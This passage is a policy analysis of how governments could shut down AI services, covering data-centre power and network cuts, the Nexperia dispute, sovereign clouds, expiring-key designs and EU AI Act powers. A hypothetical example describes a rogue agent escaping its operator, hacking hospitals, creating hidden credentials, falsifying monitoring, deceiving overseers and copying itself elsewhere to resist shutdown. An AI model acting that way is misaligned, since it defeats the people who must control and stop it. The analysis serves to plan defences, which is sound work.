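In 2022 the negotiators wanted a host with no financial interest in TikTok, so that it would report problems and stop the service if necessary. But Oracle now hosts the app, checks its security and owns part of it, so a shutdown would cost it money as both a shareholder and a supplier. The deal also removed the agency that was to direct Oracle to act in an emergency. ITIF thinks the venture's greater independence from TikTok mostly offsets the loss of CFIUS oversight, but that may be true only for data protection.

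The US government may need the shutdown right less than before, because the company running the American service is now in the United States, where officials can order it to stop, as they ordered Anthropic. Few other governments could get the same result. ByteDance's investors preferred a partial sale to leaving because the US market was so valuable, and the sale still took 21 months after the law passed. Most countries would find it easier to ask for a trusted local host than to force a foreign AI company to sell its local business. The idea of a trusted local host also underlies the "sovereign" clouds some technology firms sell.

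## Cutting a data centre's power or network connections

A government that has no agreement with a trusted host, like the one drafted for TikTok, can still act directly against the data centre if the machines are on its territory. Officials can try to cut off the building's electricity, disconnect it from the internet, or order its operators to switch off particular machines.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues (28 October 2026), examines whether American officials could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully do so quickly. The paper covers American models in American facilities, so the obstacles it describes arise even when no foreign party is involved.

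### A ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer, or the firm that deploys the system | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
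| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Officials miss a connection, or lack a suitable legal power |
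| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

If the parent company refuses to help, most of the actions on the first three rungs are unavailable, because the developer carries them out. The government then has to turn to the data centre's operator, the network companies or the utility.

In the paper's invented example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space and power for their computers. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments it calls consulting fees. It also creates new credentials for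 itself, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. More generally, an AI system might resist shutdown by falsifying its operators' monitoring data or deceiving the people who could order it.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. Most suspensions of a foreign service would likewise involve serious danger, but officials would still have to follow the law. They also concede that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up on other machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

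### Finding the machines

The IP address that users connect to often belongs to a content delivery network, or to equipment that spreads requests over several data centres, so it may not reveal which building holds the model weights. The parent company knows the location, and so does the cloud provider if there is one. If neither will help, officials have to work it out from network records, leases, electricity contracts and chip sales.

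Cutting off a data centre is much easier if the government already knows where the AI system runs. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments already have the technology to track shipments of AI chips and inspect data centres. Chips that securely report their own location are much further off, with no working prototypes yet. Shipment records can help inspectors find a building, but they do not show which model a tenant is running there.

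Registers of large sites would also miss many of the relevant machines. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, describes draft rules from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. The rules would register the owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 megawatts (MW) with a high-voltage connection. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. A server with eight leading AI chips draws roughly ten kilowatts, so a tenant with a hundred such servers uses about 1 MW, a fiftieth of the threshold, and may occupy one room in a building full of other companies.

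### Why the machines keep running without the grid

Cutting a data centre's utility power might not stop the AI system within 24 hours. When the supply fails, batteries take over immediately and power the machines for some minutes while diesel or gas generators start. Many sites store enough fuel to run the generators for a day or more and have contracts for further deliveries. Officials could block those deliveries, but the generators would keep running until the tanks were empty.

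Data centres in northern Virginia have repeatedly switched to backup power on a large scale. Those that switched during an event in July 2024 had been drawing about 1,500 MW, and those that switched on 17 February 2025 had been drawing about the same amount, according to PJM. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) traces the July 2024 event to a failed lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from surges, and to the grid equipment's repeated attempts to restore the line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns grid operators that large amounts of data-centre demand can drop off the grid even when protective equipment handles a fault normally.

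The largest event began shortly before 8 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled free on a transmission line. Within about half a minute, data centres drawing 2,970 MW had disconnected from the grid. The drop in demand raised the voltage, and a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, disconnected as a result about a minute later. Wharton puts the total at approximately 3,800 MW. The owners switched back to the grid within 30 minutes.

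These events are good evidence that backup systems take over quickly, but weaker evidence about how long they last. The grid was still available, and in the 2026 event the generators had to run for half an hour at most, so the events don't show whether they could have run for a day.

Disconnecting a large data centre can also disturb the grid. When demand suddenly falls, frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or set off further disturbances. In July 2026, PJM lost about 3.8% of its demand and took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limits. Neighbouring grids helped absorb the surplus, with PJM's net exports rising by almost 3,200 MW in half a minute. A country with a demand of 2,600 MW would lose the same share by disconnecting one 100 MW site, and might have weaker links to its neighbours. The utility could avoid most of the disturbance by reducing generation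 as it disconnected the site. If it cut the power abruptly, the disturbance could affect the public while the AI system kept running on the site's generators.

### Emergency powers over electricity

The US government can order data centres off the grid within a day if electricity is short. On 17 May 2026, during unusual heat, PJM (2026) asked for permission to direct data centres to use their backup generators instead of grid power. It also asked for the order to state explicitly that utilities could disconnect them. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an order the next day, which applied until 20 May (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). In a later application, PJM described a new procedure for helping large customers start their backup generators within 15 minutes, as a last resort before it reduces the voltage or cuts customers off.

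The law behind these orders is poorly suited to an AI emergency. Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary require the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity in an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of generating facilities (Gibson Dunn, 2026), and an AI agent hacking hospitals would cause neither. The May order also cited "other causes", so government lawyers might argue that the section covers other kinds of danger. Even then, the government would be using a law meant to keep electricity flowing to cut it off, and the May order assumed that the data centres would keep computing on their own generators.

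Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules did not plan for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility whose activity could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

Colgan and colleagues nevertheless consider the courts the realistic route if private firms do not act voluntarily. Courts can act quickly, as the suspension of X in Brazil showed, although the judge there already had a case before him. To stop a data centre this way, a government would need a statute that clearly covers the situation and a court application largely drafted in advance.

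Texas comes closer to having a built-in way to cut a data centre's power. A 2025 state law requires utilities to prepare to reduce large sites' power use when ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, has to shed demand in an emergency, according to theCUBE Research. The law covers sites of 75 MW or more that connect from 31 December 2025, and utilities must have any necessary equipment installed before a site connects. The utility acts on ERCOT's instructions.

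Another government could likewise make a cut-off switch a condition of connecting a data centre to the grid. To suspend an AI system this way, the law would have to let officials use the switch for reasons other than a power shortage. The switch would also have to disconnect the batteries and generators, and the rule would have to cover data centres that draw far less than 75 MW. According to Colgan and colleagues, current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision, though one proposed British clause deals with data centres directly.

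### Cutting the network connections

A machine without a network connection can keep computing, but users cannot reach it and an agent running on it cannot act on anything outside. Unlike cutting the power, disconnecting the machine preserves its working memory, which may help investigators establish what the agent was doing. It can also be easier to reverse, because restoring service may require only plugging the cables back in.

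Finding every network connection to a data centre is difficult. Large data centres usually buy service from several carriers, whose cables enter the building by different routes so that a single digging accident cannot cut it off. Cloud companies often have private fibre between their own sites. A tenant may also keep a satellite or mobile connection so that its engineers can access the machines during a failure. Colgan and colleagues point out that officials would have to reach many private companies, and that missing a single path could defeat the measure. They consider the available legal powers unsuited to the task, untested, or both.

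Carriers working from outside will often have to disconnect the whole building. From inside the building, a colocation operator typically manages the room where the carriers' cables meet the tenants' cables, so it can unplug one tenant's cables without affecting the others. However, it may overlook a private link that the tenant installed itself.

### Stopping particular machines

The operator's staff can also cut the electricity to one tenant by opening the circuit breakers that feed its racks. These breakers sit between the machines and the backup supply, so the batteries and generators cannot keep the machines running. The utility has no access to the breakers. Staff do not need the tenant's passwords, but they need to know which racks to cut off.

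In a cloud data centre, one customer's work may be spread across machines that other customers also use, and it can move between machines. Cutting power to a rack may therefore interrupt unrelated businesses and leave part of the AI system running. The cloud provider can stop the system's programs through its control plane, the software that manages its machines, but its administrators may be abroad. A local technician can still cut power to the machines, though this disrupts other customers more.

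Shutting down a data centre could do considerable harm, because the same building may hold a hospital's records, a bank's payment system and the government's own websites. Many data centres have an emergency switch that cuts all power to a room, including battery power. It would stop the AI system in seconds, along with everything else in the room. Cutting power to a whole district would do even more harm. The largest cluster of data centres in northern Virginia can draw more than 4,200 MW, according to findings by the utility Dominion included in Wharton's presentation.

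The times in the following table are estimates based on how the equipment works, and they exclude the time needed to obtain legal authority.

| | Cutting grid power | Cutting network links from outside | Ordering the operator to stop particular machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to disconnect the building; possibly days until the generators run out | Hours if there are many carriers | Minutes to hours after staff receive the order |
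| Precision | A building or district | Usually a building | One tenant, rack or program |
| Harm to others | Grid disturbance; all tenants lose power if the backup fails | All tenants lose their connections | Little in a colocation building; more where customers share machines |
| Main weakness | Backup power | A missed connection | Staff who refuse or cannot identify the machines |

An order to the operator is the best option if the staff cooperate. If they refuse, the police can enter where the law allows it, but they will need an engineer who understands the building's wiring. A government that has the floor plans and a list of tenants could do this within a day. Without them, officials may be tempted to switch off the entire building because they cannot tell which part to leave on.

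### When the owner is abroad

A data centre is within the state's enforcement jurisdiction even if its owner is foreign, so officials can enter it and have an engineer open the breakers. How much help they can expect depends partly on who runs the site. If a foreign firm does, its head office may tell local managers to refuse. An independent local operator has more to lose by defying its own government, but it will hesitate to cut off a paying tenant unless the law protects it from being sued for breach of contract. Shutting down the site could also cut off users in neighbouring countries whose governments want to keep the service.

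The bigger difficulty is that the parent company probably has copies of the system elsewhere. Large online services usually run at several sites, and their software sends requests to another site when one stops responding. Companies do this to guard against fires and power failures, but it works just as well when a government cuts off a site. Within minutes, users in the country could be getting answers from servers abroad, perhaps slightly more slowly. Contracts or data protection laws may require the company to process their data locally, but a company defying a suspension order may ignore those too.

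Colgan and colleagues list access to computers outside American jurisdiction among the reasons why cutting grid power might fail. This is a greater problem for most other countries, which have far fewer of the world's AI data centres. Shutting down the local machines turns an in-country deployment into a remote one, so the government must also order internet providers to block the service. If it waits until the traffic has moved abroad, users will have access in the meantime, so the network blocks should be ready before the power is cut.

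Cutting a data centre's power or network connections can be enough when the local machines hold the only copy that matters, such as a model that a ministry or company runs for its own staff. It can also stop an agent that is attacking other computers from inside the country, which blocking public access would not do.

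## Separating the local operation from its parent: Nexperia and sovereign clouds

Switching off machines is much easier if the people who run them answer to someone inside the country. A government can try to arrange this during a crisis by taking control of a local company away from its foreign owner. It can also arrange it beforehand by admitting a service only if local staff can run and stop it on their own.

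The Netherlands tried the first approach in 2025 with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia is not an AI company, and the Dutch government wanted to keep the company's factories running. But the case shows what a state can and cannot command when a foreign owner resists. American cloud companies sell a version of the second approach as "sovereign cloud".

### The order and the court

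Nexperia grew out of Philips and was part of the Dutch chip company NXP until Chinese investors bought it in 2017. The Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority in 2019. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers need in large numbers. Its European factories, mainly in Germany and Britain, produce silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test the chips, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a 19 November letter to parliament. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70% of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

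The economics minister, Vincent Karremans, later gave parliament a timeline, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (Karremans, 2025). On 18 September 2025 his ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he largely owned. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites. On 25 September Karremans decided in principle to intervene, and on 30 September he issued an order.

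Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952. Article 2, quoted in a parliamentary question recorded by Tweede Kamer (2025), lets a minister give orders to whoever holds the rights to certain goods if he considers this necessary to keep the goods available in preparation for an emergency. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* describes the order as a one-year ban on changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes what sounds like a narrower power to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European business or Europe's supply of chips. Karremans insisted that the state was only supervising the company and had not taken it over. Normal production could continue, and his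 November letter said that it had to.

As Karremans explained in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (2025), the order worked through the head office's control over its subsidiaries at home and abroad, so the board's cooperation was very important. But the board included Zhang, whose conduct had prompted the order.

A court removed that obstacle. On 1 October several other directors requested an investigation from the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. The next day the Chamber provisionally suspended Zhang and temporarily removed the shareholder's power to make decisions. After a hearing on 6 and 7 October it kept him suspended, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise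 Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

The Dutch government says it was not responsible for these measures, and the court says the minister's order played no role in its later decision to uphold them. But the order and the measures were less separate in practice. The state joined the case and supported the directors' requests. Karremans told parliament that it did so partly because suspending Zhang would make the board more likely to cooperate with the order.

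The Enterprise Chamber acted about a day after the directors' request, while the minister needed five days to turn a decision in principle into an order. The court could move that fast because Nexperia's own directors had brought it evidence from inside the company. A government with a 24-hour limit might prefer the court for its speed, but the local subsidiary of a foreign AI company may have no director willing to do the same. A court that protects a company's interests may also see no reason to stop a profitable service that endangers the public.

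### Retaliation

Dutch officials informed China of the order almost immediately and stressed that it was not directed against the country. On 4 October, four days after the order, Chinese officials told the Dutch government that an export control on Nexperia's Chinese sites would take effect that day. The sites now needed a licence to deliver chips to customers. Delays and uncertainty about the licences caused shortages, and some companies had to stop production.

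Nexperia's Chinese units also stopped obeying their head office, according to Nexperia. The head office said it could no longer guarantee the quality or authenticity of products that left the Chinese plant from 13 October. On 26 October it stopped sending wafers to Dongguan because, it said, the local managers had failed to pay for them as agreed (Malay Mail's *Nexperia suspends wafer shipments, citing lack of payment*, 2025). A month later it published an open letter to the managers of its subsidiaries, saying it had been unable to reach them directly in the usual ways (Nexperia, 2025).

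The Chinese side describes the same weeks differently. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), a report on a Chinese state website, quotes the unit's chief executive, John Chang, as saying that the unit lost its wafer supply, its systems went offline and it could no longer access the head office's data. The unit had customers and orders, but no wafers to process.

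Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. Nexperia still had to inform him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. One of his reasons was that the company no longer showed signs of the behaviour that had worried him, but he also wrote that China seemed to be granting export permits and that suspending the order would help the talks. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the Chinese measures "a show of goodwill". The export control probably helped end the order, though the government never said it had given in.

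The court's measures stayed in force because the minister could not trade them away in a negotiation. This made the separation more durable, but it also meant the government could not offer China what Wingtech most wanted, which was control of the company.

### What each side could command

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and upheld its measures. It found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been run properly, although it had not yet established mismanagement. By then the company's Chinese divisions had in practice split from its European and Southeast Asian divisions.

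Both sides have since replaced much of what they lost. The Chinese unit found Chinese wafer suppliers and says it shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at other manufacturers, and its revenue grew again in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026).

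The lawsuits have grown too. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related Dutch company, and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines that Wingtech says can reach €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) adds that Wingtech plans to appeal and considers the ruling to have no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials are now looking for outside investors, and deny that they want to expropriate Wingtech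 or divide the company.

Karremans argues that without the intervention the European factories would have disappeared, leaving Europe dependent on China for these chips. That is plausible if the closure plans were as advanced as he says. He also argued that supply had been secure because each half of the company needed the other, and that the order would preserve this mutual dependence. Over the following year, however, both halves worked to reduce it.

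Nexperia's head office could not make the managers of the Dongguan plant it owned obey, and the managers, who had the machines and the workers, could not make the company send wafers from Europe. Each side's legal control extended to little beyond the people and property that its own courts and police could reach.

The same would apply if a court put the local subsidiary of a foreign AI company under an administrator. The administrator could give orders to its staff, open its data centre, and use its bank accounts and contracts, but could not make the parent company supply new versions of the model or fix security flaws. The parent could also cancel any system administrator accounts that it controlled from abroad.

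Most governments would also start from a weaker position than the Dutch, who had the group's head office on their territory. Most would have only a branch, as China did with the Dongguan plant. That plant replaced its foreign wafers in less than a year, but an AI branch could hardly replace a leading model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training one grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

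A government that wants to suspend a service needs much less from the parent than one that wants to keep a factory open. If the parent cuts off the separated local operation, the service stops, which is what the government wanted. The cutoff becomes a problem when officials want to restore the service and need the parent's help.

A country that suspends an American AI model may also face retaliation through other services and goods it gets from American companies, such as email, cloud storage and chips. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Chavez (2026) recounts in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had disconnected him. The company later corrected this after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off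 or lose the service entirely. Before suspending a foreign system, a government should know what else it gets from the same company and the same country, and how long it could manage without it.

### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud separates a local operation from its parent by agreement, before any dispute. The customer gets a large foreign provider's technology, but local people run it or hold some of its controls. The label now also covers AI services. American providers normally control the accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure, so the value of a sovereign cloud depends on which of these they give up.

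Residents of the European Union operate the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and Amazon plans to gradually restrict this work to EU citizens. The cloud's governance is separate from that of Amazon's other regions. For a suspension, having local administrators is the most useful feature, because officials can compel them to stop a model. AWS has also said that it designed the cloud to keep running if it loses contact with the rest of the world, and that its European staff will have access to a copy of the source code.

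Microsoft has promised customer-held encryption keys and European oversight of its operations. A customer with its own key can stop the provider from reading stored data. The key protects data less while an AI system is running, because the system has to read a question to answer it. It also gives control to the customer, who may want to keep using a service the government wants to stop.

Control over updates is the hardest to transfer from the parent company. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if the company were forced to stop its service. Local engineers could in principle use the code to repair faults, but they would have to understand an enormous body of software that other people wrote, and the copy would start to go out of date once updates ended. When the American government banned the Russian security software Kaspersky, it eased the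 break by letting American users receive updates for a while, but another government might choose not to.

Google sells several degrees of separation, from software controls on its own machines to clouds that local partners run. The most separate option is an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to outside networks. Nobody abroad can log in and restart a model that local staff have stopped, and the cloud's software cannot pass users' requests to a server in another country. But staff have to bring in every update by hand, and the system cannot serve the public over the internet.

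Providers built these products mainly to protect customers from an American cutoff, but Chavez doubts that the products can do so. A sanctions order overrides any contract, so a sovereign cloud can only slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a local partner grounds to challenge it. The same product may work better as a way for the local government to stop a foreign-owned model. Local staff need code, spare parts and years of expertise to keep a cloud running on their own, but to stop a model they need a working administrator account and permission to use it, and their own government can order them to act.

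A cloud under "European" control may still be outside a particular country's control. The first data centres of Amazon's sovereign cloud are in the German state of Brandenburg, where German police can enter them and German courts can compel the staff. An Italian authority would need German help, as with any other foreign site. The safeguards that Chavez describes are designs and promises rather than results of a disconnection test. Before relying on such a cloud, a government would want to see local staff stop a model with every link to the parent cut, and the parent's engineers then fail to restart it.

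### The EU's sovereignty levels

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest level would require infrastructure to be in the EU, and the highest would require the provider to control its full supply chain, free from interference by countries outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and in some cases replace a foreign service with a European one. The middle levels could exclude American providers, although the Commission could certify some companies from outside Europe.

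Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, referring to foreign governments. Chavez replies that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software, models and updates, so Europe could spend years and billions of euros and remain exposed. He would rather Washington promise to cut off service only on narrow grounds, give allies advance notice, and maintain service for essential uses such as health care. That promise would be useful, but he acknowledges that a later administration could revoke it unless Congress wrote it into law.

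Ownership matters less to the power to suspend a system than this debate suggests. Even the lowest level of assurance would put the machines where officials could reach them, and higher levels might add an operator without a foreign head office. But the obligation covers only what government agencies use, so a bank or a private citizen could go on using a model that runs in Virginia or Hangzhou, which officials could not reach under any level of assurance.

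### Design example: a key that expires after six hours

A technical separation could make the local copy of a model depend on continued local consent. In a hypothetical design, the government lets a foreign company run its model in a data centre in the country on condition that a local trustee, such as a public agency or an independent firm, holds the keys needed to run it.

The company delivers the model weights in encrypted form. When a machine starts, it sends the trustee a signed statement of the software it is running, a step known as attestation. If the trustee has approved that software, it sends back a key valid for six hours. The machine decrypts the weights into protected memory and begins to answer users. Shortly before the key expires, the machine requests a renewal. If none arrives, it erases the key and the decrypted weights and stops.

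The erasure is essential. If the key only unlocked the file at startup, a running copy would already have the weights in memory and could continue for months without requesting the key again.

Suppose ministers decide at 9:00 that the model must stop, and the trustee refuses to renew any keys from 11:00. Each copy of the model then runs until its current key expires.

| Copy | Last renewal | Stops at | Time since the decision |
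|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5:30 | 11:30 | 2 h 30 min |
| B | 8:00 | 14:00 | 5 h |
| C | 10:45 | 16:45 | 7 h 45 min |

No copy can run past 17:00, eight hours after the decision. If the renewals are spread evenly over the day, half the copies will have stopped by 14:00. Every copy stops within six hours of the order reaching the trustee, so the order could arrive up to 18 hours after the decision and still meet a 24-hour limit. A key that lasted 24 hours would leave no time to deliver the order.

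The machines stop when they receive nothing from the trustee, so the parent company cannot keep them running by cutting that connection. But they would also stop if the trustee's computers broke down. If the computers failed at 11:00 and nobody repaired them, a hospital using the model would lose it by 17:00, even though no official had ordered a shutdown.

More frequent renewals reduce this risk. If the machines renew every hour and each key still lasts six hours, every copy has at least five hours left, so a shorter breakdown stops nothing. A refusal to renew still stops every copy within six hours. The government could also appoint three trustees and require any two of them to approve each renewal. The system would then keep running if one trustee failed, but officials would have to get two of them to refuse in order to suspend it.

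Renewals can also continue after the order if the parent has bribed the trustee or an intruder has stolen its signing key. The copies would then run indefinitely, and officials would have to go to the data centre and open the circuit breakers.

Other copies of the weights are the larger problem. The parent company, which made them, presumably keeps an unencrypted original and could redirect users to servers abroad, so network blocks would still be necessary, as with any in-country deployment. The parent might also have installed a second copy in the country under its own key, which only an inspection could reveal. And it could write an update that ignores the expiry time, so the trustee would have to inspect every update before approving it, as Oracle was to do for some of TikTok's software. These inspections would delay urgent security fixes.

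The design makes restoration easy. Once the trustee resumes renewals, the machines can reload the encrypted file without the parent's help, provided the file is still there. The trustee should therefore keep a spare copy. A company might accept the design to gain access to the market, and because encryption also makes its weights harder to steal.

### How mature the technology is

Keys and login tokens that expire are routine in computing, but it is hard to enforce the expiry against the owner of the machine, who can open the case, tamper with its clock or try to read the weights out of memory. The protected memory in the example relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a program uses it. Chavez judges that this protection is improving for running AI models but is not yet a complete solution.

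*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (James Petrie, 2024) also proposes a design in which AI chips disable themselves unless they have a current licence from a regulator. Petrie argues that manufacturers could add this to some existing chips within about a year by updating their firmware, the basic software built into a device. The chips would need to verify their firmware, reject older versions and store the licence state securely. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do all three. Someone with physical access could still attack the hardware, though Petrie expects this to be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. The paper does not show that the design would work in a data centre whose owner wanted to defeat it.

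A chip licence would cover models that an encrypted file cannot, including downloaded open-weight models, because the chip stops whatever is running on it. This also makes it less precise, since refusing the licence for a chip that serves several customers cuts them all off.

Chip licensing would also make the government depend on a foreign chipmaker instead of the foreign parent. A chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and the manufacturer of most leading AI chips, Nvidia, is American. A government could ask Nvidia to recognise its regulator as the issuer of licences for chips sold in the country. Without that agreement, whoever controlled the licences abroad, rather than the country's own officials, could switch off its data centres.

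## What EU law allows against a provider outside the Union

A government that has not arranged for a trusted host or an expiring key has to use the powers already in its statutes. The European Union is a good place to test how far such powers go because it has more law on AI than most places. Suppose a company outside the EU trains a model, runs it on servers in its own country, and sells customers in Portugal an AI agent built on it. Officials in Lisbon learn that the agent has been breaking into hospital computers and altering patients' records, and the company does not answer when they email it.

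Several EU laws would let an authority issue an order the same day, but most of those orders would go to the company that isn't responding. A 2019 law on unsafe products also allows orders to internet providers and app stores, though for this agent the decision to use that power would probably be made in Brussels.

### Who may act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them, such as chatbots and agents. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of agency that checks whether toys and machines are safe, supervise most systems.

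*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division in July 2026. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone enforces the Act against the provider when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. It is also solely responsible for AI built into a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

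The agent in the example therefore falls under the AI Office's authority, as would most well-known chatbots. Under Article 75(2a), the Portuguese authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into the matter. The AI Office must reply without undue delay, but it has up to four months to say whether it will act.

Portugal keeps some power to act on its own. The AI Office's exclusive role covers only the provider and its group, so national authorities still supervise a Portuguese law firm or bank that uses the agent. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, and Portugal could pass an emergency law on that ground.

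### Measures against the model

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is in effect binding because a provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Perez. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the provider first but does not require it.

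The company has a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts. A recital of the Act, reproduced on the legal reference site Springlex, gives model providers this and the other procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the 2019 product law. In urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards, so the Commission could lawfully make its request on the Tuesday.

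The European Commission gave itself a second fast option in Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can take interim measures against a model's provider, including keeping the model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

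This power may not survive a court challenge. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft implementing regulation, arguing that the AI Act allows interim measures only against systems and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. It also complained that the draft gave companies no right to be heard, and warned that such measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models. The Commission kept the interim measures but extended the time companies have to answer preliminary findings before a fine from 14 days to 21.

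CCIA's first objection is serious. The regulation is based on two provisions about how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine, and neither obviously authorizes taking a model off the market. CCIA's second objection is weaker, because the Act already gives model providers a right to be heard. The dispute may also matter less than it seems, since Article 93 allows the same restriction and sets no minimum waiting period.

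The Commission may move more slowly than the law allows. Its powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, but it describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), expects the AI Office to turn to formal powers when dialogue does not resolve its concerns. If a company did not respond, officials would have a good reason to skip the dialogue.

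Both measures are weak mainly because only the provider has to carry them out. A fine of 3% of turnover will put little pressure on a company with no European customers or bank accounts, and it won't stop the agent within 24 hours.

### The authorised representative

A Commission decision addressed to a company takes effect only when the Commission notifies the company. Italy had to send its order against DeepSeek through an embassy, and a representative inside the EU can prevent such delays. Article 54 of the AI Act requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint one. Friedl (2025) points out that other EU laws, including the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, have similar requirements.

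According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*, the provider's EU representative must cooperate with the authorities, who can address it instead of the provider. An official could therefore serve an order on an office in Dublin or Vienna within the hour. But the representative may be a law firm or a specialist service company with no access to the control plane, in which case it can only forward the order.

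The official may also find that the representative has resigned. Article 54(5) requires a representative to end its mandate if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, and to tell the AI Office at once. The rule keeps representatives from continuing to act for providers that break the law, but it can remove the government's only local contact during an emergency. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a departing representative to keep accepting orders until the provider appoints another.

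The requirement to appoint a representative has two further gaps. Article 54 exempts providers of open-source models unless the models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Article 22 also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to appoint a representative, but the Omnibus postponed that duty to December 2027 at the earliest.

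### Measures against the system

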